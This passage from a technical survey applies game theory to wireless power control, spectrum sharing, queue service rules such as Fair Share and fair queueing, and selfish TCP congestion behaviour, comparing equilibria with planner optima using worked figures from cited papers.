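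No other set of powers that gives every phone its target uses less power for any phone than this equilibrium. To see this, take any other such set and let the phones start from silence. In the first round, no phone needs more power than it has in that set, because it meets no interference. In every later round the interference is still no higher than in that set, so the powers never exceed it as they settle at the equilibrium. A planner who has to meet the same targets would choose the same powers. Meshkati, Guo and colleagues (2007) recall in *A Unified Approach to Energy-Efficient Power Control in Large CDMA Systems* that total power is lowest if every phone meets its requirement exactly. The over-use ratio and the price of anarchy are therefore both 1.

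Unlike ALOHA users with fixed rate demands, phones cannot get stuck at a second equilibrium that wastes energy, because the power each phone needs rises linearly with the others' powers and the resulting equations have only one solution.

The cell still has limited capacity. With eleven phones, each needs a received power of 1.5, ten times what each needs with five. Twelve phones cannot all reach an SINR of 6 at any power, because interference from the other eleven keeps each phone's SINR below 64/11, or about 5.8. If all twelve kept raising their power to reach the target, they would end up at maximum power and every call would fail, so the network has to turn one call away.

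### Bits per joule

A phone that sends data has no such target. Its utility is usually the number of bits delivered per joule,

u = R f(g)/p,

where R is the data rate, p the transmit power and f(g) the share of packets that arrive without error. For packets of L bits, a common approximation is f(g) = (1 − e^(−g))^L.

With the other phones' powers fixed, a phone's SINR is proportional to its own power, so it maximises f(g)/g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

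g f′(g) = f(g).

At the target SINR, 1% more power delivers 1% more packets. At a lower SINR a phone would gain more than 1%, and at a higher one less. For 20-bit packets (L = 20), the condition becomes 20g = e^g − 1, so the target g is about 4.51, and 80% of packets arrive. For 100-bit packets, the target is 6.48.

The condition does not depend on a phone's distance from the base station or the number of other phones, so every phone aims for the same SINR. A distant phone needs more power to reach that SINR and gets fewer bits per joule. A phone that cannot reach it transmits at maximum power. Meshkati and colleagues report that the game has exactly one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal here.

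### A small cut in every phone's power

If every phone cuts its power by 1%, signals and interference both fall by 1%, but the noise stays the same. Each SINR therefore falls by only (1 − s)%, where s is the share of interference in the total disturbance (interference plus noise). At the equilibrium, a 1% drop in SINR reduces delivered packets by 1%, so each phone delivers (1 − s)% fewer packets using 1% less power. Its bits per joule rise by about s%.

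At equilibrium, s equals (K − 1)g/G. With ten phones and G = 64, s is 0.63, so if every phone cut its power by 1%, each would get about 0.63% more bits per joule. *Pricing and power control in a multicell wireless data network* (2001) reports the same kind of inefficiency when phones in several cells interfere with each other, under either of two rules for assigning phones to base stations.

How far should the phones cut? Suppose a planner keeps all received powers equal. Each phone's bits per joule are then proportional to f(g)/q, which equals f(g)(G − (K − 1)g)/g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

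g f′(g) × (1 − (K − 1)g/G) = f(g).

Selfish phones leave out the extra factor when they choose their power. A phone that raises its power alone by 1% raises its SINR by 1%, but if all phones raise their power by 1%, each SINR rises by only 1 − (K − 1)g/G percent. *A Repeated Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Decentralized Power Control* (Le Treust and Lasaulce, 2010) derives the same condition for G = 1 and proves that every user prefers the planner's point to the equilibrium.

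The two conditions give these results for 20-bit packets and G = 64. The ratios apply to each phone separately, so there is no need to add up utilities.

| Phones | SINR, selfish | SINR, planner | Power, selfish ÷ planner | Bits per joule, planner ÷ selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.51 | 4.13 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 3.60 | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| 14 | 4.51 | 3.16 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 4.51 | 3.06 | 39 | 18.5 |

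At equilibrium, ten selfish phones use 70% more power than under the planner and get 18% fewer bits per joule. But they deliver 80% of their packets, compared with 57% under the planner, who saves energy by accepting more failures. Users who cared about speed would prefer the equilibrium, as they would in the queue where users want throughput and low delay.

The loss grows sharply between ten and fifteen phones because the SINR target stays at 4.51 as the cell fills. Fourteen interferers at that SINR take up 63.2 of the 64 units of spreading gain, and the formula for q divides by the remaining 0.8. The planner stays well below this limit by lowering the target as the cell fills. *Energy-Efficient Power Control in Impulse Radio UWB Wireless Networks* covers the opposite case, where the spreading gain is large relative to the number of users and the equilibrium approaches the planner's solution.

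With sixteen phones, the target is out of reach, since 15 × 4.51 is 67.7. If all are equally far from the base station, every phone transmits at maximum power and gets an SINR of at most 4.27. About three quarters of the packets still arrive, so users might notice only that their batteries drain faster. The planner's solution delivers about 31 times as many bits per joule if the power cap allows a received power of 10 times the noise, and about 300 times as many if it allows 100 times the noise.

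Admitting fewer phones also helps. Meshkati, Poor and colleagues show in *A Utility-Based Approach to Power Control and Receiver Design* that the sum of the utilities peaks when each phone gets half the bits per joule it would get alone. In this example that means about eight selfish phones, whose utilities add up to four times that of a single phone in an empty cell. The utilities of fifteen selfish phones add up to less than a fifth of it.

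A planner can sometimes do better than equalizing received powers. Le Treust and Lasaulce prove that their solution is Pareto efficient if the set of achievable utilities, or its complement, is convex, which they acknowledge is not always the case. With fifteen phones, letting nine transmit at a time in rotation would raise the average utility by another 28%.

The order of moves also matters. At the queue, a leader who committed to a rate first sent more, and the follower lost. In the power game, the leader uses less power than at the Nash equilibrium, and every phone does better. With fifteen phones, the leader aims for an SINR of 3.28 and nearly doubles its own bits per joule, while the others get about 2.5 times as many as before. A phone therefore gains more by following than by leading. With ten phones, every gain is below 1%.

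### Two links with unequal gains

In Bacci and colleagues' example, two transmitters each send 20-bit packets to their own receivers, with G = 4. Transmitter 1 has a gain of 0.75 to its own receiver and 0.25 to the other. Transmitter 2 is better placed, with a gain of 1 to its own receiver, but it interferes more, with a gain of 0.5 to the other. Both aim for an SINR of 4.5. The planner maximises the unweighted sum of the utilities. Powers are in multiples of the noise power, and utilities are in comparable units.

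| | Equilibrium | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Power of transmitter 1 | 2.99 | 2.20 |
| Power of transmitter 2 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| Utility of transmitter 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 |
| Utility of transmitter 2 | 0.407 | 0.446 |

The selfish transmitters use 32% more power in total than the planner would, but their joint utility is only about 7% lower. Bits per joule change slowly near their peak, so a large excess of power can reduce utility only slightly. Both transmitters gain from the planner's choice, transmitter 1 by about 3% and transmitter 2 by about 10%.

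Bacci and colleagues also analyse a version in which each terminal either transmits at one fixed power or stays silent. One terminal is far from both receivers, and its signal gets through only if the near terminal is silent. The near terminal always does better by transmitting, so the far one stays silent and saves its battery. Neither terminal wastes power and the total utility is as high as it can be, but the far terminal gets nothing. When both can choose any power up to the limit, as in the table, each gets about 80% of its packets through.

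### Receivers that remove interference

The base station in the ten-phone example uses a matched filter, which uses one phone's code to detect its signal and treats everything else as noise. A decorrelator uses all the phones' codes to remove the other signals entirely, though this also amplifies the background noise. A phone's SINR then depends on how many other phones there are, but not on how strongly they transmit. The externality disappears, and Meshkati, Poor and colleagues find no difference between the selfish solution and the planner's.

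The minimum mean square error (MMSE) receiver balances removing interference against amplifying noise, and gives a higher SINR than any other linear receiver. The phones still affect each other, but only slightly. At a ratio of phones to spreading gain of 0.22, roughly that of fifteen phones in the table, the large-system formulas give a planner's SINR of 4.46 instead of 4.51. The loss in bits per joule is about 0.02%, compared with a factor of 18 for the matched filter.

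If users can choose the receiver as well as the power, each selfishly chooses the MMSE receiver, because it reaches any SINR with the least power. This also helps the other users. At a target SINR of 4.51, the matched filter can serve up to 0.22 phones per unit of spreading gain, and the MMSE receiver up to 1.22. To use the MMSE receiver, the base station needs to know every phone's code and channel, so it has to do more computation.

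Better receivers do not change what a device counts as energy. *Energy Efficiency in Multi-Hop CDMA Networks* (2008) adds the power that the device's own circuits draw, whether or not it transmits strongly. If the circuits draw a constant power c, the utility becomes f(g)/(p + c) and the condition becomes

g f′(g) = f(g) × p/(p + c).

The right-hand side is now smaller, so the user aims for a higher SINR. If the circuits draw as much power as the transmitter, the target for 20-bit packets rises from 4.51 to about 5.38. The paper finds that all users would still benefit if each cut power slightly, except with the decorrelator.

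### Users who only want speed

A device plugged into the wall may ignore energy use and maximise its data rate. If the receiver treats interference as noise, the standard formula for the highest reliable rate is log₂(1 + SINR) bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Each user's rate rises with its own power whatever the others do, so every user transmits at full power. Meshkati and colleagues describe a charge on power as the usual remedy in games with this utility.

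Suppose two identical links interfere, with each signal reaching the other link's receiver at a quarter of the strength it has at its own. Let P be the maximum received power of a wanted signal in multiples of the noise power. *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels* (2014) cites proofs that the total rate of two links is always highest with either both at full power or one at full power and the other silent. In this example, both at full power, which is the equilibrium, is best up to P of about 17. At P = 100, the equilibrium gives a total of 4.55 bits per second per hertz, while one link transmitting alone would get 6.66.

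A similar rule holds when many links share one receiver. *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization* (2011) finds that either all links or just one should be on to maximize the total rate. With ten links and no spreading, all ten together get 0.74 bits per second per hertz when each is received at one tenth of the noise power, while one alone gets 0.14. When each is received at 10 times the noise power, all ten together get 1.50 and one alone gets 3.46.

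*Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007) models systems such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that each divide a fixed power budget over the frequencies of a shared band. A user's best response is to water-fill, putting more power where noise and interference are low. When signals fade equally at all frequencies and the other users spread their power evenly, noise and interference are the same across the band, so the best response is to spread evenly too. Under equal fading, it is therefore always an equilibrium for everyone to spread evenly. This is the only equilibrium if, at each receiver, the gains from all interferers add up to less than the gain from the wanted transmitter.

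Alternatively, each user can keep to half the band and concentrate its power there. With two users and a cross gain of one quarter, the rates per user, in bits per second per hertz of the whole band, are as follows.

| Power relative to noise | Both use the whole band | Each uses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.32 | 5.48 |

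When both users transmit over the whole band, the rate never exceeds log₂ 5, or about 2.32, because more power raises the interference as fast as the signal. When they use separate halves, the rate grows without limit as power increases, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. Total power is the same in both cases, as it was in the Braess-type paradox with two base stations. The selfish users over-use bandwidth, since each occupies the whole band instead of half.

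Selfish users do not keep to their halves. At a power of 100, a user who moves some of its power into the other's half, while the other stays put, raises its own rate from 3.83 to 4.14 and lowers the other's from 3.83 to 1.74.

Etkin and colleagues prove that in an efficient allocation, the two users never overlap in frequency if the product of the cross gains exceeds the product of the direct gains. With weaker interference, a planner can do better by letting them overlap, as the first row of the table shows.

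### When full power does no harm

Etkin and colleagues note that when power is low relative to noise, noise limits the rates, so cooperation matters little. For two identical links, according to *A New Outer Bound and the Noisy-Interference Sum-Rate Capacity* (2007), sharing the whole band beats dividing time or frequency if the cross gain a is at most (√(1 + 2P) − 1)/(2P). At a = 1/4, this holds for P up to 4, where the two columns of the table cross.

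A stronger result covers weaker interference. *Sum Capacity of the Gaussian Interference Channel in the Low Interference Regime* (2008) proves that if the interference is weak enough, two links that transmit at full power and treat each other's signals as noise reach the highest total rate that any method of coding and decoding could achieve. For identical links, *Noisy-interference Sum-rate Capacity of Parallel Gaussian Interference Channels* (2009) gives the condition as a at most 1/4 and

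P ≤ (√a − 2a)/(2a²).

If the interfering signal has 1% of the strength of the wanted one, full power is optimal as long as the wanted signal is at most 400 times as strong as the noise. At 10%, the limit falls to 5.8 times. Neighbours behind thick walls may well meet this condition, but two Wi-Fi networks in the same flat would not.

*Distributed Power Control for Equal-Priority NGSO Mega-Constellation Coexistence* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates both situations. Two satellite operators, at altitudes of 550 and 630 kilometres, serve the same area on the same frequencies. Each has 20 beams and 150 watts, and divides its power by water-filling to maximise the total data rate of its own customers. Ordinarily, a customer's dish points away from the other operator's satellite, and the equilibrium reaches 95.7% of the best joint allocation the researchers found. When the two satellites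 are only 2 to 3 degrees apart as seen from the ground, it reaches 56.5%.

In the close case, the joint allocation is worse than the equilibrium for the weakest customers. The 5th-percentile SINR is about 0.02 at the equilibrium and 0.006 under the joint allocation, because a planner who maximises total rate gives up on poor links. If both operators ignored each other, the 5th-percentile SINR would be about 0.47, and the total rate would be only 4% lower than at the equilibrium. Yuan and colleagues do not estimate how often satellites line up this closely, so the 56.5% cannot be read as an average loss.

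### Receivers that decode the other signal

The bad outcomes for users who want speed depend on receivers treating interference as noise. Berry and Tse (2010), in *Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel*, let each user choose any coding and decoding method. They use a simplified channel in which a signal is a stack of bits. The receiver loses the bits below the noise level, and where bits from two senders land on the same level, it sees only their sum, with 1 + 1 counting as 0.

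Suppose each receiver gets its own user's signal with three bits above the noise and the other user's with two. The other user's top two bits land on the lower two levels. If both users send fresh data on all three levels, each receiver gets only its top bit clean, for a rate of 1. Neither user can raise its rate by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

But if both users leave the middle level empty, each user's top bit lands on the other's empty level and the bottom level is free of interference, so each gets a rate of 2. Neither gains by filling its middle level, because the other's top bit would interfere there. This is also an equilibrium, and its total rate of 4 is the most the channel can carry. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

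Berry and Tse prove that this simplified channel always has an efficient equilibrium, and they describe the equilibrium rates of the ordinary noisy channel to within 1 bit per second per hertz. The users must know the strength of every signal and each other's coding scheme. Etkin and colleagues assume that receivers treat interference as noise, partly because practical limits such as decoder complexity and uncertain channel measurements may rule out more sophisticated decoding.

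## Flow control at a shared queue

A sender can limit its traffic by setting a rate, as in the queue game where users maximise throughput divided by delay. It can also set a window, which is a limit on the number of packets it may have in the network at once, and send a new packet only when an acknowledgement comes back. With a window of W packets and a round trip of D seconds, it sends W/D packets per second.

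### Windows that grow without limit

Jain (1989), in *A Delay-Based Approach for Congestion Avoidance in Interconnected Heterogeneous Computer Networks*, derived the best window for users who want high throughput and low delay. A user with window Wᵢ and round-trip delay D has throughput Wᵢ/D, so its ratio of throughput to delay is Wᵢ/D². A selfish user maximises this ratio by setting Wᵢ = D/(2D′), where D′ is the increase in delay for each packet added to the network. A planner who maximises the same ratio for all traffic together gets the same formula, but for the sum of the windows.

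One of Jain's examples is a loop of identical servers with random service times. With eleven servers, the round trip takes 10 plus the total number of packets, in units of one service time. The planner would set the total window to 10. A selfish user's best window is 10 packets larger than everyone else's combined. Two users cannot each have a window 10 packets larger than the other's, so the game has no equilibrium. If both start at 5 and take turns choosing their best windows, the first moves to 15, the second to 25, and the first to 35. By then their payoffs have fallen from 0.0125 each to 0.0071 for the first and 0.0051 for the second.

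When users choose their sending rates, the game has an equilibrium, because a user who raises its rate does not change the other users' rates and bears the full increase in delay on its own packets. If users choose window sizes instead, a user who enlarges its window lengthens the round trip, which also slows the other senders and frees capacity for that user.

Jain simulated nine users on a path that worked best with three packets in total. When each user maximised its own ratio, the average window kept rising. Jain rejected that rule in favour of one in which each user adds a packet to its window while the delay stays flat and cuts the window by an eighth once the delay rises. The nine windows then stayed between 1 packet, the minimum allowed, and 2 packets. This rule relies on every user cooperating. It also relies on servers taking a fixed time per packet, because the delay stays flat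 until a queue forms only if that time is fixed.

Users who know that there are n of them could also correct the selfish formula by each taking 1/(2n − 1) of their selfishly best window. Two users in the loop then settle at 5 each, because the selfishly best window for each is 10 + 5 = 15, and a third of that is 5. But if n is set at 2 and there are four users, their windows again grow without limit.

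Yemini (1981), in *Selfish Optimization in Computer Networks*, had already studied the queue game with two connections. At equilibrium each connection uses a third of the capacity, although the two rates add up to half the capacity in every efficient outcome. Yemini attributes the loss to each connection varying only its own rate when it looks for an improvement. If the two changed their rates together, each one's payoff would reflect the full effect of the change, and they would settle at a quarter of the capacity each.

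### Who bears the congestion

In these studies, the link serves packets in order of arrival and the designer can change only the senders. Shenker instead leaves the senders selfish and changes the order in which the link serves packets.

User i again sends at an average rate rᵢ, and the switch (here, a router) serves one packet per unit of time on average. User i's congestion cᵢ is the average number of its packets at the switch, which equals rᵢ times their average delay. The user's utility rises with rᵢ and falls with cᵢ, and the switch has no access to it.

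If the switch never idles while packets are waiting, the queues add up to

c₁ + c₂ + … = R/(1 − R),

where R is the sum of the rates. The order of service cannot change this total, but it decides how the users share it. Under FIFO each user's part is proportional to its rate, so cᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − R). A switch could instead put one user's packets ahead of the rest, and the others would wait longer by exactly as much as that user's queue shortened.

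A user who sends slightly more lengthens its own queue and usually the other users' queues too. It stops raising its rate when the extra rate is no longer worth the growth of its own queue. Pareto efficiency requires it to stop when the extra rate is no longer worth the growth of the total queue, which is 1/(1 − R)² per unit of rate. The two conditions agree only if the other users' queues do not grow.

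Under FIFO, when one user sends faster, the other users' queues always grow. When two users each send at rate 0.25, a small increase by one of them adds 4 units of queue per unit of rate, 3 to the sender's own queue and 1 to the other user's. No FIFO equilibrium is therefore Pareto efficient. Shenker proves the same for every rule under which an increase in one user's traffic always lengthens the others' queues.

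### No rule is efficient for everybody

Shenker then considers a broad class of service rules that includes FIFO, last in first out, and serving the users in turn. These rules treat all users alike and meet a technical condition, and when one user sends more, that user's queue grows and nobody else's shrinks. No rule in the class makes the equilibrium efficient for every possible set of preferences.

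The reason is easiest to see with two users. Any pair of rates can be an equilibrium for some preferences, so at every pair of rates, the rule would have to make a user's own queue grow as much as the total queue when that user raises their rate. User 1's queue would then equal the total queue minus a term that depends only on r₂, and user 2's would equal the total minus a term that depends only on r₁. Since the two queues add up to the total, the total would have to equal the sum of those two terms.

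The total queue is not the sum of a term in r₁ and a term in r₂. If it were, the total when both send at 0.4 plus the total when both send at 0.1 would equal the sum of the totals for the two cases where one sends at 0.4 and the other at 0.1. The first sum is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the second is 1 + 1 = 2.

Letting users send extra signals about their preferences does not help on its own. Shenker reports that a switch can achieve efficiency for all preferences if it uses such signals and is also allowed to sit idle while packets wait. Changing the order of service cannot achieve this without the threat of wasted capacity.

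### Fair Share

Shenker recommends a rule called Fair Share. The switch splits each user's traffic into priority levels and serves a lower level only when no packet of a higher level is present. The top level takes from every user an amount of traffic equal to the lightest user's rate. The next level takes the rest of the second-lightest user's traffic and an equal amount from each heavier user, and so on. For four users with rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the traffic is split as follows.

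| User | Level A (first) | Level B | Level C | Level D (last) | Average delay, Fair Share | Average delay, FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | – | – | – | 1.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – | 1.59 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | 2.50 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.70 | 4 |

If user 4 raises its rate from 0.4 to 0.6, every user's delay under FIFO rises from 4 to 20. Under Fair Share, the extra packets go into level D, so the other three users' delays do not change, and user 4's delay rises to about 30.

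*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) applies the same formula to agents who share a production cost. The agent with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what production would cost if everybody asked for that amount. The next agent pays the same, plus an equal share of the additional cost if all the remaining agents asked for the second-smallest amount.

An equilibrium under any rule in Shenker's class can be efficient only if all users send at the same rate, and the rates in an efficient equilibrium are also an equilibrium under Fair Share. If one user then sends slightly more than the others, Fair Share puts the excess in a new lowest priority level, so that user alone bears the resulting growth of the queue. So if all users have the same preferences, the Fair Share equilibrium is efficient.

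Fair Share is also the only rule in the class that gives any one of these guarantees:

- There is always exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- A user who has picked its best rate never prefers another user's rate and queue to its own, whatever the others do.
- A user gains nothing by committing to a rate first and letting the others adjust.
- A user's queue is never longer than it would be if everybody else sent at that user's rate.

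The last guarantee protects light users even from a broken or malicious sender. It offers no protection to a user who asks for more than an equal share of the capacity, since the queue would overflow if everyone sent that much.

These results assume that users' willingness to accept a longer queue for a higher rate does not increase as their rate and queue grow. Users who maximize throughput divided by delay violate this assumption. If ten such users each sent at a rate of 0.05, using half the capacity in total, each would have a throughput-to-delay ratio of 0.025 under Fair Share. One of them could increase its ratio to 0.044 by raising its rate to 0.25, so the equal split is not an equilibrium.

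### An example with numbers

Suppose each user's utility is r − 0.25c, so that each packet adds 1 and each unit of time it spends at the switch subtracts 0.25. A planner chooses the total load R to maximise total utility, R − 0.25R/(1 − R). The slope is zero when (1 − R)² = 0.25, so the best load is 0.5, which gives a total utility of 0.25.

Under FIFO a user's slope is 1 − 0.25 × (1 − R + r)/(1 − R)². With N identical users, r is R/N, and setting the slope to zero gives

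4(1 − R)² = (1 − R) + R/N.

| Users | Load under FIFO | Average delay | Total utility | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 0.235 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 0.128 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 3.9 | 0.021 | 12 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0 | infinite |

When there are very many users, each has a negligible effect on the delay and ignores it. Users keep adding traffic until a packet waits 4 units of time, when the loss from waiting equals the packet's value. Similarly, in random access with a cost per attempt, the total cost of users' attempts equals the full value of the channel.

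Under Fair Share, when all rates are equal, a user's own queue grows by the full 1/(1 − R)² per unit increase in that user's rate. Users therefore face the same condition as the planner and settle at a load of 0.5, however many there are. With ten users, each gets a payoff of 0.025 instead of 0.013.

Users also reach the equilibrium more reliably under Fair Share than under FIFO. Suppose ten FIFO users are each 0.001 above their equilibrium rate and all correct at once. Each sees too much traffic from the other nine and cuts its rate to about 0.005 below the equilibrium, and the next correction overshoots by five times as much. Shenker shows that under Fair Share the corrections end within as many rounds as there are users, as long as the rates start close to the equilibrium.

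### Users who differ

Fair Share no longer has a clear advantage when users' preferences differ. Suppose user 1 keeps the utility r − c/4 and user 2, who minds delay less, has r − c/9.

| | FIFO | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of users 1 and 2 | 0.09, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.42 |
| Utilities of users 1 and 2 | 0.019, 0.387 | 0.125, 0.250 |
| Total utility | 0.406 | 0.375 |

The Fair Share outcome is not efficient. If user 1 sent 0.02 less and user 2 sent 0.02 more, the total queue would stay the same. The switch could then move 0.12 of the queue from user 1 to user 2, and both would be better off, with utilities of 0.135 and 0.257. FIFO yields a higher sum of utilities, but it leaves user 1 with almost nothing, and the sum means little if the utilities only rank outcomes.

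Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, do add utilities, and calculate the worst price of anarchy over all the preferences users might have. Their users share a cost that grows with the square of total use, which is simpler than a real queue, and FIFO means paying in proportion to use. Written as optimum divided by equilibrium, the results are:

| Users | FIFO | Fair Share |
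|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 10.75 | 2.83 |

FIFO is slightly better than Fair Share for two or three users and much worse for many. Its ratio grows in proportion to the number of users, while Fair Share's grows only with the logarithm of that number. A mixture of the two does a little better than either. With ten users, the best mixture puts each packet into a Fair Share queue with probability 0.59 and otherwise into a FIFO queue, for a ratio of 2.08.

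### A separate queue for each source

A practical version of this idea predates the theory. Nagle saw three ways out of the tragedy of the commons in packet networks. The first, voluntary cooperation, tends to break down as the number of players increases. The second, issuing commands, works only where behaviour is easy to monitor, and good behaviour by a computer on a network is hard to define from outside. That left the third, changing the rules so that behaving well is in each player's interest.

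Nagle proposed that a switch keep a separate queue for each source computer and take one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. A computer that floods the switch only lengthens its own queue, and if it sends enough, its packets expire before their turn comes. A computer's best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting at each switch, because it then never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. If the switch runs out of memory, it drops a packet from the longest queue.

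Nagle admitted that making each switch fair does not make the whole network fair. The scheme works better at a bottleneck such as the entrance to a long-distance network than at a switch in the middle, where packets from many places meet.

Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, fixed the scheme's bias towards sources with long packets. When a switch takes one packet from each queue in turn, a source that sends 1,000-byte packets would get 25 times the capacity of one that sends 40-byte packets. Their switch calculates when each packet would finish if the link served the queues one bit at a time, and sends the packets in order of those finishing times.

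Demers and colleagues also had to decide who counts as a user. If each source gets one share, a busy file server gets no more than a laptop. If each program gets one, people will start several programs to get more. They chose to give one share to each pair of source and destination, although a malicious source could still take more by sending to many destinations.

In one simulation, a file transfer and an interactive session shared a link with a source that sent at twice the link's capacity and never slowed down. The two ordinary connections got almost nothing under FIFO but got their fair shares under fair queueing. The flooding source got much less than its fair share under fair queueing, because the switch counted even dropped packets toward that share.

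Shenker does not claim that fair queueing and Fair Share are mathematically related. Both aim to shield users from each other, but the theorems apply only to Fair Share. The simulations of Demers and colleagues show that fair queueing needs senders to follow a sensible rule for sending data. With six file transfers and a crude rule, the link carried 12% less useful traffic than it could have.

### Is it right to design for selfish users?

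Shenker objects to a universal cooperative rule partly because users would have to state their preferences in advance. Similarly, people watching television cannot say what contrast they want but can turn the knob until the picture looks right. Designing for selfish users also has a drawback, since no service rule in the class can guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome when users differ. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how many senders would cooperate, which the model does not specify.

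The theorems cover a single switch. Shenker notes that traffic leaving one switch no longer arrives at the next at purely random moments, which complicates the analysis. Most of the results still hold if one ignores this, but the comparison between users does not, because users on different routes face different queues.

Longer routes also create a problem that fair switches cannot solve. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998) simulates one TCP connection sharing a 1.5 Mbit/s link with three senders that never slow down. The three senders' packets then had to cross a link of only 0.128 Mbit/s, where most were dropped. Under FIFO, useful traffic on the first link fell to 10% of normal. Giving each sender an equal turn at the first switch raised this only to 35%, because the three senders still filled three quarters of the link, mostly with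 packets that were later dropped.

Floyd and Fall add that separate queues give senders an incentive "in the wrong direction", to keep their queues from ever running empty. In Nagle's analysis, a sender's best strategy also keeps its queue from running empty, but with only one packet in it, because Nagle assumes that senders benefit from short delays. A sender that benefits only from throughput has no reason to limit itself to one packet. Floyd and Fall prefer to keep FIFO, which takes less processing on fast links and lets a short burst of packets through together. They propose that routers detect and restrict heavy senders that do not slow down when packets are lost.

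*The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* answers part of this objection. In its simulations, selfish senders make simple changes to improve their own throughput, and these changes greatly reduce the waste. The senders do not need feedback from routers, and they do not need to calculate their fair share. They gain nothing from packets that a later link will drop, so they have an incentive to stop sending them. This incentive does not apply to senders that do not care about throughput, such as attackers.

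In a later paper, *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*, Friedman and Shenker also object that Nash equilibrium is the wrong prediction for users who know little about each other or their own payoffs and who change their settings at different times. This objection applies more to FIFO, where the outcome depends on how and when users adjust, than to Fair Share. Under Fair Share, users reach the equilibrium even if they learn very cautiously and give up a rate only when the best result it could still give is worse than the worst result another rate could give.

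## Internet congestion control as a choice of the sender

A TCP sender does not know how fast the path to its receiver is, so it finds out by trial. Under Reno, it adds one packet to its window in every round trip without a loss, and halves the window when a packet goes missing. CUBIC cuts the window only to 70%, and its regrowth depends on time instead of round trips. If the window was W packets at the moment of the loss, then t seconds later it is

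W + 0.4(t − K)³, where K is the cube root of 0.75W.

If a sender's congestion window is 1,000 packets when a packet is lost and the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, CUBIC returns to 1,000 packets after about 9 seconds and Reno after 20.

Two Reno senders with equal round-trip times tend towards equal windows, as the textbook chapter *Dynamics of TCP* explains. If their windows are 30 and 10, both grow by one packet per round trip, so the gap stays at 20. Each loss that hits both senders halves the gap, first to 10 and then to 5. This requires both senders to follow the same rule. The router only drops packets, and the software on each sending machine determines the response.

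### Senders that retune Reno

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) studied a game in which each sender tries to maximise its own throughput by choosing how fast to increase its window and how far to cut it. They looked for Nash equilibria by analysis and simulation.

When senders used Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers dropped packets only when their memory was full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. A likely reason is that Reno often stalled after losing more than a few packets at once, so an aggressive sender slowed itself down. Later versions of TCP can recover from many losses without stalling because they use selective acknowledgements, which show exactly which packets arrived. With these versions the equilibria were very inefficient, even when routers began dropping packets before their memory was full.

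A separate queue for each connection would protect connections from one another, but Akella and colleagues found that a much simpler rule, based on a scheme called CHOKe, also restored efficiency. A router running CHOKe does not need to record what each connection has sent. It compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue, and drops both if they belong to the same connection. If a connection fills half the queue, about half of its new packets are dropped this way, compared with 1% for a connection that fills 1% of the queue.

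Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier Internet could have worked even with greedy senders, but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them. This is now mostly of historical interest, because the large senders have since replaced Reno's rule instead of retuning it.

### Several connections at once

A sender can also follow the standard rule exactly and take more by opening several connections. Download programs already did this when Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, asked what happens if everybody does. In their model, users with unlimited data share one link of capacity C, and user i opens nᵢ connections with a round trip of Rᵢ. All connections face the same loss rate and therefore have the same average window, so user i's throughput is

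C × (nᵢ/Rᵢ) / (sum of nⱼ/Rⱼ over all users j).

A user's share of the link always rises with nᵢ, the number of connections that user opens. Among ten users with equal round-trip times, one who opens ten connections while the others open one each gets 53% of the link instead of 10%. At the only Nash equilibrium, everyone opens as many connections as the system allows.

If all ten have the same limit, each is back at 10%, but the extra connections cause more losses. On a 10 Mbit/s link with a round trip of 240 milliseconds, the model gives these figures:

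| Connections per user | Share of each user | Packets lost | Packets sent per packet delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.08% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 10% | 20% | 1.25 |

The link is fully used in every row, so Zhang and colleagues measure the inefficiency by the number of packets sent. As the limit on connections rises, the loss rate approaches 100%, and the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

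The price of anarchy is bounded if users' utility includes a penalty for each packet they send. Suppose a user's utility is its throughput minus β for each packet sent, with β between 0 and 1. Users then stop adding connections before the loss rate reaches 1 − β, so they send fewer than 1/β packets per packet delivered. With two users and β = 0.7 on the same link, each opens about 660 connections and 22% of packets are lost. They send 1.29 packets per packet delivered, below the limit of 1.43.

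The figure of 1.29 makes the equilibrium look better than it is. Each user still gets half the link, but its utility is about a third of what it would be if each user opened one connection, because the penalty for sending packets now nearly cancels the value of the delivered ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users' concern about this burden may partly explain why parallel connections have not caused a collapse. They do not measure how much real users care about it.

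### Senders that never slow down

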